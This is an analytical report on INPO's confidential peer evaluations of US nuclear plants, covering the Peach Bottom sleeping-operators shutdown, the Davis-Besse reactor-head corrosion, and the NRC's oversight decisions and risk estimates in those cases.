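According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. INPO employees lead the team, but many members are operators and managers on loan from other utilities, and the team usually includes an executive adviser from the industry. In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind. These visitors know good practice from their own work, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

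The team watches people at work, talks to them and examines their records. It observes control room crews handling simulated emergencies and, where the timing allows, a refuelling shutdown or a restart. It covers technical departments such as maintenance and chemistry, and matters that run across departments, including safety culture. Evaluators compare what they see with written objectives that go beyond the legal minimum. During a 1985 visit to the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, one evaluator applied the objective that managers should monitor activities at the station. He found that managers and supervisors were not involved enough in the daily coaching of staff and recommended that they go out and watch the work more often.

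At the end of the visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. INPO also uses this meeting to share subjective impressions that it leaves out of the written report, hoping that the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance. The chief executive then learns the plant's rating, which ranges from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety has shrunk substantially). INPO introduced these ratings after its 1983 workshop for chief executives and keeps them private.

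The rating gives executives a clear summary of a long technical report, but it is harder for outsiders to interpret. The number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed roughly constant over the years to 2007, which INPO attributed to its rising standards. If so, plants improved even though their ratings didn't, but only INPO and its members can compare the old standards with the new ones. By then, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade, including the years when INPO's teams failed to catch the corrosion of the reactor head at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

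### What happens after the visit

The utility responds to each finding with a commitment to fix the problem, and INPO includes these commitments in the final report. Later teams check whether the fixes worked, and INPO makes extra visits to the lowest-rated plants between evaluations. If a utility does not respond, INPO's president can take the matter to its chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though it had never done so as of 2007.

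Suspension from INPO would make insurance hard to get, and INPO's findings put pressure on a reluctant company mainly through this link to insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluation reports for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant. According to Camacho, insurers also use INPO's practices as a key reference in setting premiums. A bad evaluation can therefore cost a utility money without INPO imposing a fine. Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

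Besides evaluating plants, INPO runs programs to assist its members, accredit their training and share operating experience. Accreditation covers the training for 12 kinds of job, from shift manager to radiation protection technician. INPO helps to evaluate the training, but a separate board decides whether to accredit it and, every four years, whether to renew the accreditation. At most two of the board's five sitting members may come from utilities. The others come from universities or from training outside the nuclear industry, or are nominated by the NRC. The board can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

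INPO collects reports of faults and near misses, looks for patterns and sends the lessons to every plant. For example, main generator failures serious enough to interrupt production or prolong a shutdown doubled between 1999 and 2003, and unplanned scrams caused by generator faults rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. No single plant would have seen enough failures to notice the trend. INPO sent specialists to inspect generators from 2004, and by 2007 it thought the trend had stopped getting worse.

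The system has weak points at every stage. A team visits a plant only briefly, on a date the plant knows in advance. Visiting peers may be lenient with a plant whose staff will one day evaluate their own. INPO's board consists of executives from the companies it rates. Above all, an executive can listen to the findings, promise improvements and carry on as before.

### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

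On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its two reactors at Peach Bottom because operators had been sleeping on duty. It was the first order of its kind. Time's *Wake Me If It's a Meltdown* reported that the NRC was following up a tip, and that control room operators and supervisors had regularly slept on shift for at least five months. The order, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* reproduces, called continued operation an "immediate threat to the public health and safety".

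INPO had been warning the utility for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted this history in a long letter of 11 January 1988 to the chairman of a special committee of the utility's board. The letter became public because John Austin (1988), the utility's chief operating officer and one of the executives Pate criticised, forwarded it to the NRC.

The first warning followed an evaluation in December 1984. INPO told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were generally unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers hesitated to enforce higher standards because they expected headquarters to overrule them, and people used company tradition as an excuse to leave things as they were. INPO was describing a poor safety culture more than a year and a half before INSAG introduced the term.

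INPO brought Peach Bottom's next evaluation forward to December 1985 and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that INPO sent a special letter about it. In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods during a startup. Similar errors had already occurred at other plants, and Peach Bottom could have learned from them. Pate met the two top executives privately to complain that they had not trained their operators on those errors.

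The NRC was equally dissatisfied. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by licensed operators, which it attributed in part to a "generally complacent attitude". The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive in November. At about the same time, INPO raised the plant's rating from 5 to 4 because some areas had improved. If Time's figure of five months is right, operators were already sleeping regularly by then or began to within weeks. INPO's team had noticed that poor supervision of operators was behind many of the plant's mishaps, but it apparently did not discover the sleeping.

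Six engineers from General Electric discovered it. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to sit with each shift and make the operators more professional. They tried without success to tell its managers what they saw, then reported it to the NRC.

Pate had to insist before the company let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. The records were a seven-inch pile of interview notes with no summary or conclusions. Individual witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there with both reactors running. Operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands and paper balls. One crew had thrown a quality inspector out of the control room and laughed about it afterwards. Some of this was hearsay or a single person's word, but the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* also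 cited NRC testimony that three of the four control room staff had been asleep at the same time at least twice.

### INPO's pressure on the board

After the shutdown, the company blamed the plant's operators, while INPO thought the cause lay at headquarters. In August 1987, Pate told the special committee of the board that the company's basic approach to managing its reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The chief operating officer flew to Atlanta to rebut this, citing a review by an outside consulting firm. The next day, the president of that firm told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters and that he had said so to the company weeks earlier.

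In September INPO evaluated the plant again and put it back in category 5. When a team presented further criticism in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company. In a blunt letter in January 1988, Pate held the corporate organisation responsible. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences, and he feared that operators across the country would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of their colleagues. He asked the company to share the letter with the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the chairman of the NRC, and sent copies for every director.

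Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but accepted that senior management was fully responsible. By then the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and was looking for an outsider to lead it. In the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, the chief executive named plant leadership and station culture as the main themes and told employees that the company could not address them in isolation. The NRC voted to allow a restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine that was then the largest in the NRC's history. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators.

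In this episode, INPO was good at identifying the problem but had little power to fix it. It identified the attitude of managers as the problem 27 months before the shutdown and told the right people in plain language, but they did very little until the NRC closed the plant. INPO had much more influence after that, because the company could not restart without the NRC's consent, and the NRC shared INPO's view of where the blame lay.

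Pate's remedies are open to dispute. He wanted the company to strengthen its line managers and cut back on the extra monitors and committees it was planning, which he thought would weaken the managers' authority. He believed that the General Electric engineers, whom the operators resented as outsiders, had probably made the operators' behaviour worse. The engineers may have done so, but they also brought that behaviour to light, after the company's own managers had ignored them. The Kemeny Commission had recommended a separate safety group in every company for situations in which line management is itself the problem, and INSAG later did the same.

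### Did INPO make plants safer?

American plants improved greatly after 1979. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant had a capacity factor of 63 per cent, meaning it produced 63 per cent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year. By 2007 the median was above 91 per cent. The typical plant had gone from six automatic scrams a year to none, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates among workers had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

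It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined at the start, so there was no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, it stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant, tightened its requirements for equipment and operator training, and began to publish regular assessments of each company's performance. Operators lengthened the interval between refuellings from 12 months to 18, which raises the capacity factor whether or not a plant becomes safer. Utilities also replaced old equipment, such as leaking steam generators.

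The utilities also had a strong financial reason to increase their output. Raising the capacity factor of a 1,000-megawatt plant from 63 to 91 per cent produces about 2.45 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth some $98 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), he gave the utilities most of the credit for the improvement and described INPO as one of several organisations that had helped.

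Output and scram rates mainly measure reliability. The frequency of severe accidents would be a better measure of safety, but there have been too few to estimate it reliably. Reliability and safety often go together, since good maintenance serves both, but a plant can also run without interruption because its managers keep postponing a shutdown it needs.

Supporters of INPO often cite a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Camacho says the study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study is Humera Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), for which Khan built a computer simulation. Khan modelled how information flows between INPO and the plants, then linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to represent what the utility learns from INPO.

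A simulation of this kind calculates the consequences of the modeller's assumptions. If the modeller assumes that plants learn from each other's faults through INPO and that this learning reduces faults, the simulated plants will break down less often. The simulation can show how such effects build up over time and whether their size is plausible, but it cannot show that they happened. That would require evidence from real plants with and without INPO. Rees based his favourable verdict on a close study of the industry, which is better evidence of how INPO influences people, but he also had no comparison group of plants unaffected by INPO.

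The Peach Bottom case suggests that trying to separate INPO's effects from the NRC's may be somewhat misguided. INPO's pressure achieved little there until the NRC acted, and the NRC's fine and private meetings in 1986 had not changed the operators' behaviour either. Each probably makes the other more effective. An executive has more reason to listen to INPO's private criticism if ignoring it might lead to a public shutdown, and experienced peers can explain what is wrong with a company's management in far more detail than a list of violations does.

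### Candour and public scrutiny

INPO and its members agree to keep evaluation reports confidential, and members try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. The main argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. A shift supervisor will probably tell a visiting colleague more if the conversation cannot end up in a newspaper, and the visitor can pass on a suspicion that he could not prove in court. In 1985, for example, INPO told Philadelphia Electric of its impression that plant managers expected headquarters to undermine them. If such remarks were public, lawyers would want evidence for each one, and most would disappear from the reports. Utilities that compete to sell electricity would also be less willing to share their failures.

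Confidentiality also protects companies that do nothing. In 1986, people living near Peach Bottom could read the NRC's criticism of the plant, but they could not find out that the industry's own experts had placed it in the lowest of five categories. Researchers cannot check whether plants with poor ratings go on to have more trouble, so nobody outside the industry knows how good INPO's judgement is.

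INPO is subject to some partial checks. The insurer sees the reports. INPO encourages plants to show their results to the NRC, and NRC staff may watch some of its fieldwork if the members agree. If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it must make sure the report reaches the NRC. An advisory council drawn mainly from outside the industry reviews INPO's work, but the council has no power over the board. Most of these arrangements depend on the consent of the companies under review.

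Executives at Philadelphia Electric received the frank private criticism that confidentiality is meant to make possible, and they resisted it for three years. Keeping peer reviews private for the sake of candour is therefore justified only where a regulator also inspects the plants, publishes its findings and can order a plant to close. Publishing ratings after, say, ten years would let outsiders test INPO's judgement and would probably do little to discourage candour, since most of the executives concerned would have moved on.

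### The start-ups of 2026

American regulators now rely heavily on INPO. Ho Nieh, the chairman of the NRC, told Camacho in April 2026 that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credited INPO with making today's levels of safety and reliability possible. INPO also wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which presents the country's safety record to other governments. Nieh is in a good position to judge, but he also has an interest in making the argument. The NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing under instructions from the White House, and Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending a plan to inspect power plants less.

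Meanwhile new companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, are developing reactors, and few have built one before. Nine companies were in a Department of Energy pilot program that aimed to have advanced reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Camacho found that only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programs. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

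INPO's figures look better when the whole market is counted. Its supplier program had 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies and was in early talks with five more. Place said that together these were most of the leading companies in the field. But the supplier program is mainly for exchanging experience, and a company can belong to it without accepting the evaluations and ratings that come with operating a plant as a full member.

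The start-ups have some reasonable grounds for hesitating. INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants, as Place concedes, and a small reactor with few staff may not need a team of 20 visitors or a dozen accredited training programs. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how it would oversee commercial microreactors. He said Aalo would follow good practices from INPO and others in the meantime. Morris, the former NRC official, said the start-ups were hesitating because they question anything that does not add directly to their profits, and newcomers have not yet seen how INPO's work can pay for itself through better reliability.

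INPO replies, as its founders did in 1979, that an accident at one company would endanger them all. Place also argues that cooperation lowers costs. INPO has invited newcomers onto a committee meant to adapt its support to their needs. Some newcomers want help with training because they plan to operate their reactors themselves, without a utility.

The founders' argument is weaker for a start-up than it was for a utility in 1979. A utility with several plants in service could lose most of its income because of someone else's accident. A start-up without an operating reactor has little income to lose, and its investors can lose only what they have put in. The established utilities have far more to fear from an accident than the start-up does, yet they cannot make it join. Insurers might be able to require membership once there are commercial reactors to insure.

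Waiting will become harder to justify as more reactors start up. Mark Peters, president of the American Nuclear Society, wrote in *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (POWER Magazine, 2026) that five reactor designs had reached a self-sustaining chain reaction since June.

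## The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant, on Lake Erie in Ohio, discovered that acid had been eating into the steel lid of the reactor for years. In one place only a thin metal liner still held in the cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ranked the discovery as the most serious safety issue the American nuclear industry had faced since Three Mile Island. The plant had seemed well supervised. INPO evaluated it, two NRC inspectors worked there full time, and the NRC considered its owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

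### How acid got through the steel

The reactor head was an 80-ton dome of carbon steel, 18 feet across, bolted as a lid onto the vessel that holds the fuel. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles passed through it to carry the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. Boric acid can corrode carbon steel, so a stainless steel liner covers the inside of the vessel. The outside of the head had no such protection.

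The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that slowly cracks under stress in hot reactor water. At Davis-Besse, cracks went through the walls of three nozzles near the top of the dome, and water seeped onto the head. Leaking reactor water usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do little harm. But some of the water can stay liquid beneath a crust of crystals, and the acid becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. An industry study in the late 1980s had found that concentrated acid could corrode up to 4 inches of steel a year.

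The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes how the damage was discovered. On 6 March 2002 a crew stopped repairing nozzle 3 because their machine was behaving oddly. As they withdrew the machine, the nozzle tipped over until it rested against its neighbour, which it could not have done if the steel around it had been sound. Workers had been looking for cracks, and they found the cavity by chance on 8 March after clearing about 900 pounds of boric acid off the head. (Other official accounts date the discovery to 5 or 7 March.)

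The opening measured some 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Department of Energy. The liner underneath was no more than three-eighths of an inch thick and was not designed to hold pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, but cautioned that it knew too little about the rates of corrosion and cracking to be sure.

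If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole, and the emergency pumps would have had to replace it. A core meltdown was likely only if these backup systems also failed. An NRC spokesman told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the systems could have kept the reactor cool, although it would have been "a significant challenge". The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum, a critic of the industry, replied that, according to NRC findings, such systems would not work at 82 per cent of American plants. The official estimate for Davis-Besse was far more optimistic, with about a 1 in 370 chance that a leak of this general kind would damage the core. Most of that risk came from recirculating the spilled water, which requires operators to line up and start the pumps correctly.

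### The signs that people explained away

The NRC and the industry had known about boric acid corrosion and nozzle cracks long before 2002. Operators found serious corrosion on the reactor heads of two other plants in 1987, and a year later the NRC asked operators to set up programs to control boric acid. Operators had also been finding cracked nozzles since 1986. France required thorough inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation removed, and its operators began replacing reactor heads. American engineers were less worried because the cracks grew slowly and ran lengthwise, so they were unlikely to break a nozzle off. In 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that someone would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage.

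That conclusion depended on people being able to see the head. At Davis-Besse they had to look through 18 openings, each 5 inches by 7, around the base of the structure on top of the head. FirstEnergy could have modified the structure to give better access, but it postponed the work for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

In mid-1998 the plant's unidentified leakage, the water loss left after operators subtract known leaks from their estimate of the total, began to rise. It went from about 0.06 gallons a minute or less to as much as 0.8. In 1999 the staff traced most of the increase to a faulty relief valve and repaired it, and NRC inspectors described the staff's efforts as effective. But the rate then settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, well above the old level. Since the NRC allowed 1 gallon a minute, it did not press the company to explain the difference. FirstEnergy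 later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had been leaking 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

Meanwhile boric acid was spreading through the containment building. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998, but they did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters normally lasted a month, but between 1998 and 2002 they clogged so often that the monitors stopped working hundreds of times. Some of the filters contained rust, which meant that carbon steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors noted these problems in 1999 and called them a "distraction to plant personnel". According to NEI, FirstEnergy took a reddish-brown stain on the air coolers as a sign that the coolers themselves were corroding. Cleaning them became routine maintenance.

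During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured boric acid on the head. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the pictures to a resident NRC inspector. The inspector did not remember seeing them, but told GAO that such pictures would not have alarmed him and that he would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting. The company cleaned only part of the head because the restart schedule left no time for the rest, but work orders recorded the job as complete. Notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that neither resident inspector had received training on boric acid. Inspectors also did not watch the company's videos of the head, according to notes from an earlier meeting of the task force.

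### The shutdown order the NRC did not issue

In the spring of 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around its nozzles. Such a crack can weaken a nozzle until the pressure inside the reactor shoots it out of the head. In an August bulletin, the NRC asked operators to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Seven reactors, including Davis-Besse, were highly susceptible to this cracking because they resembled Oconee's in age and temperature. Operators of five of the seven submitted plans to inspect in time. FirstEnergy proposed to wait until it shut down Davis-Besse for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

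The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three of them had cracks running around the nozzle. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or its head. But the NRC decided it could not order a shutdown based on evidence from other plants and needed direct proof of a leak at this one. Nobody could get that proof without shutting down the plant, a situation GAO described as a "Catch-22".

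The staff therefore drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. The NRC had no guidance for orders of this kind, so they used the five safety principles in its guidance for changes to a plant's licence. Under these principles, Davis-Besse had to comply with the inspection rules, preserve defence in depth, maintain safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the nozzles adequately. In September the staff judged that the plant met only the first principle, compliance with the inspection rules, and they later concluded that it probably did not meet that one either.

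At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and begin refuelling by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack over seven weeks. The staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but they learned after the decision that the operator would also have other duties.

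Before accepting, NRC managers had asked the staff whether they were worried about letting the plant run until mid-February. Some were, but none of them said that the cracks were probably bad enough to eject a nozzle. The burden of proof had shifted from FirstEnergy, which in September had to show that its plant was safe, to the doubters on the NRC's staff, who by the end of November had to show that it was dangerous without being able to look at the nozzles.

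CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported that FirstEnergy had told the NRC an early shutdown could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the seven extra weeks of output from the 882-megawatt plant were worth about $40 million. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had "strong justification" for ordering an early shutdown but decided against it largely to spare the company the expense. The NRC denied this. GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings and took a year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons.

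### The calculation behind the delay

NRC officials defended the delay partly with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the separate failures that would lead to it. In this case, a nozzle would have to break off and open a hole in the head, and then the emergency cooling systems would have to fail. Multiplying the two chances gives the added risk of core damage.

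| Estimate | FirstEnergy | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| A nozzle breaks off, per year | 1 in 390 | 1 in 50 |
| The core is damaged if that happens | 1 in 370 | 1 in 370 |
| Added risk of core damage, per year | 1 in 143,000 | 1 in 18,500 |

FirstEnergy started from the 16 leaking nozzles found at five similar reactors. It assumed that all the leaks had appeared within the last two fuel cycles, a combined 15 years of operation for the five reactors, which gives about 1.1 leaks per reactor per year. It then allowed for crack growth and for the chance that an inspection would miss a leak, which it put at 5 per cent, though the engineering firm Framatome had estimated 6 to 11 per cent. It also left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head, because an earlier analysis had found that they would not develop the dangerous kind of crack. The three nozzles later found to have cracks right through their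 walls were all among those four.

The NRC's estimate of the chance that a nozzle would fail was nearly eight times FirstEnergy's, but it used the company's figure for the chance that such a failure would lead to core damage. The resulting risk of core damage, 1 in 18,500 a year, was about as large as the estimated risk from everything else that could go wrong at the plant. For the seven weeks in question, the NRC put the added risk at 1 in 200,000, though scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. NRC officials argued that the added risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

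Under its own guidance, the NRC could have refused the delay without knowing about the cavity. It generally refuses a licence change that adds 1 in 100,000 or more a year to the risk of core damage, and its estimate for Davis-Besse was over five times that. Even the figure for seven weeks was ten times what the guidance suggests accepting when a plant asks to relax its operating limits.

GAO's three consultants, all professors of nuclear engineering, also criticised the calculation for ignoring corrosion and lengthwise cracks, which seldom break a nozzle but do let water out. The NRC had not worked out the uncertainty in its estimate, and the consultants believed this uncertainty was large enough to make the number of questionable value. They also claimed that a proper analysis would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown". That claim relies on a cavity that nobody had seen in November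 2001, but the consultants argued that the NRC should have expected corrosion, given the French experience and published laboratory tests. In an internal memo of 1994, the NRC had recognised that a leaking crack could corrode the head. It estimated that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength, which was reassuring only if someone knew when the leak had begun.

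GAO's own criticism was more restrained and focused on the process. GAO did not necessarily question the decision, given how little the NRC knew at the time, but it wanted the NRC to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, including how much weight to give a risk estimate. The NRC replied that it already had enough guidance and that its most senior managers had to use their judgement in unusual cases.

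### What the investigators blamed

FirstEnergy first explained that the clogged filters, fouled coolers and other symptoms "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised". In August 2002 it completed a second analysis, on why nobody had found the damage earlier, and blamed its managers for putting production ahead of safety. This was a serious admission, but also a convenient one for the parent company, which replaced the plant's management and could then blame the problem on people who had left.

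INPO also concluded, in a report for its members that later leaked, that the plant had put production ahead of safety, and in 2004 it published safety culture principles for the whole industry. But INPO's teams had been visiting Davis-Besse while acid was corroding the reactor head, and blaming the plant's managers does not explain why experienced visitors noticed nothing. In 1994, the NRC had compared its assessments of the plant with INPO's and found them in "substantial agreement". Such agreement is less reassuring when both evaluators may share a mistaken belief, in this case that a leaking nozzle would be noticed in time.

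The NRC appointed a task force of staff who had played no part in overseeing Davis-Besse, with an official from Ohio as an observer. In September 2002 the task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had failed to follow up on what other plants had learned, that the company had not given safety issues proper attention, and that the NRC had not pieced together the information it had. Most of the task force's 51 recommendations were about the NRC's own work, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

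The task force's recommendations included better training for inspectors and closer checks on corrective action programs. It also wanted the NRC to rebuild its capacity to learn from events at other plants, since the agency had closed the office for this work in 1999. According to the meeting notes, the office once had more than 80 staff, and by 2002 the equivalent of two and a half people did the work. GAO, however, counted about 33 staff before the closure. The NRC resumed its inspections of boric acid control, which it had dropped in 2000 because it rarely found time for them, but it cut their hours in 2026. Progress on the whole list was slower. By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of the 51 items that GAO was tracking. It had indefinitely postponed a study of how to estimate the risk from parts with no moving components, such as the reactor vessel.

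The task force did not examine the decision to let the plant keep running, which it left to the inspector general. It never used the term "safety culture", although it described the symptoms: managers who asked few questions, equipment that stayed in poor condition for years, and staff who cleaned up deposits without looking for their source. GAO urged the NRC to develop a way of assessing safety culture. The NRC objected that such judgements were subjective and that examining a company's organisation came too close to managing it. GAO answered that the NRC could watch for trends without managing a company, and that regulators in Finland, Canada, Britain and elsewhere were already assessing safety culture. The NRC later made safety culture part of its inspections.

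Almost everyone in the American industry believed that boric acid on a hot reactor head would stay dry and harmless. Operators of the six sister reactors worked with the same knowledge and had cracked nozzles too, but NEI reported that none of the other plants seemed to be heading for comparable damage. This suggests that culture had a good deal to do with the outcome at Davis-Besse, where the operator had left the head dirty for years and postponed work that would have made it easier to inspect. INSAG had no such comparison after Chernobyl, though this one is rough, because the plants differed in other ways and a leak may start earlier at one than at another.

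### The culture evaluation of 2003

FirstEnergy promised an independent evaluation of the plant's safety culture as part of its restart plan. Consultants led by the psychologist Sonja Haber carried it out in February 2003. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) describes a method that researchers had developed with the NRC's support around 1991. Haber's team looked for five characteristics: safety is a recognised value, accountability for it is clear, it is part of every activity, leaders promote it, and the organisation learns.

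The team studied documents and the structure of the organisation. They interviewed 88 people for about an hour each and had them rate the organisation on scales tied to descriptions of behaviour. They used checklists to record what happened at more than 50 meetings, shift changes and other activities. They also gave a written survey to all 830 permanent employees, of whom 661, or 80 per cent, completed it. With several methods, the team could check what people said about the plant against how they behaved.

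The consultants concluded that none of the five characteristics was yet "clearly evident", but some of their evidence was encouraging. Most employees said that raising problems had never been difficult, and they were filing more reports than before, including complaints about management. They were much less confident that anyone would solve the problems. The work schedule left out more than 1,400 problem reports, and the corrective action program could not keep up. The consultants warned that people might stop reporting problems if this did not improve.

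The observations showed, as the survey alone would not have, that senior managers did most of the talking in meetings they attended and that junior people rarely added information or challenged an assumption. People shared more when the senior managers were away. One regular meeting was more relaxed than the others and spent more of its time on safety, but managers cancelled it halfway through the evaluation. Top managers told the consultants that the plant's other managers did not know how to make decisions. They also believed that only "rapid, continuous, unexpected behavior" from them would bring change, an approach the consultants thought discouraged people from speaking up or taking responsibility.

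Managers believed more strongly than their staff that the organisation valued attention to safety, a gap the consultants had not usually seen at other nuclear plants. Many employees still heard mixed messages about safety and production. They noticed that the company had moved some of the managers involved in the corrosion to other posts, and felt that nobody had accepted responsibility. Editing mistakes in the company's new safety culture policy made it contradict other documents.

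The evaluation has limits. It described a plant in crisis, where many people had been working 70 to 72 hours a week for six months or longer, and there was no similar study from before 2002 to compare it with. Much of the evidence was employees' perceptions, and everyone, including the consultants, knew what had happened to the reactor head. The survey did not cover contractors, who did some of the more hazardous work. Eight of the 96 planned interviews never took place, six of them with operations staff. The consultants also did not say what result would count as good enough. In their executive summary, they found none of the five characteristics clearly evident, but their closing summary was much milder, stating only that "not all" of them were present.

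The workforce's overall score for attention to safety was high, but the consultants were worried by the disagreement between managers and staff and between departments. Someone who had seen only the overall score would have thought the culture was healthy.

### Restart and punishment

The NRC would not let Davis-Besse restart until FirstEnergy had replaced the reactor head, corrected the programs that had failed and shown that its people were ready to run the plant. Safety culture was one of the last items resolved. According to a letter from the NRC (2004) to the company, the agency inspected in December 2003 whether the company's changes to management and human performance had worked. It saw significant improvement but doubted the improvement would last. In a company survey that November, about 17 per cent of employees and contractors said management cared more about cost and schedule than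 about resolving safety and quality issues. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

By then the shutdown and repairs had cost about $640 million, or 16 times the value of the seven weeks of output. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. That was less than 1 per cent of what the company had already lost. Any utility that understood the danger would have had far more reason to fear the shutdown than the fine.

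In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for a deferred prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC in 2001, when they argued that the plant could safely run past the end of the year. Prosecutors also charged three people. Jurors acquitted one and convicted the other two, who received three years' probation and fines of $7,500 and $4,500. Both appealed.

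These convictions suggest that the company's first explanation, that its staff had seen the signs but not their significance, was incomplete. They also support the NRC's complaint that GAO gave too little weight to how much a regulator must rely on what companies tell it. But the NRC had recorded the clogged filters, the rust and the rising leak rate in its own inspection reports, and its inspectors could have asked to see the head or the videos of it.

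The NRC continued additional inspections until 2009 and reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant before it declared itself satisfied. A year later, the staff found new cracks in the nozzles during an inspection that the NRC required. The NRC believed that without this inspection the plant could have ended up in a situation like that of 2002. The new inspection rules had therefore worked, but the episode is weaker evidence that the culture had improved, because this time the company was required to inspect.

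### Indicators before the discovery

In April 2000 the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process, which rates plants by colour using inspection findings and figures that the companies report. Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best of the four colours, until workers found the cavity. Coolant leakage was one of the reported figures, and it stayed green because it was within the limit. Under the new process, inspectors also left anything the NRC considered minor out of their reports, so they stopped including the leakage.

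Davis-Besse's good ratings helped keep its later ratings high, because the NRC's regional office had several troubled plants to deal with and gave Davis-Besse less attention. For most of the year beginning in June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000, the office had no senior project engineer for the plant, and inspectors spent fewer hours there than normal. Fewer hours of inspection tend to produce fewer findings, which a rating system counts in the plant's favour.

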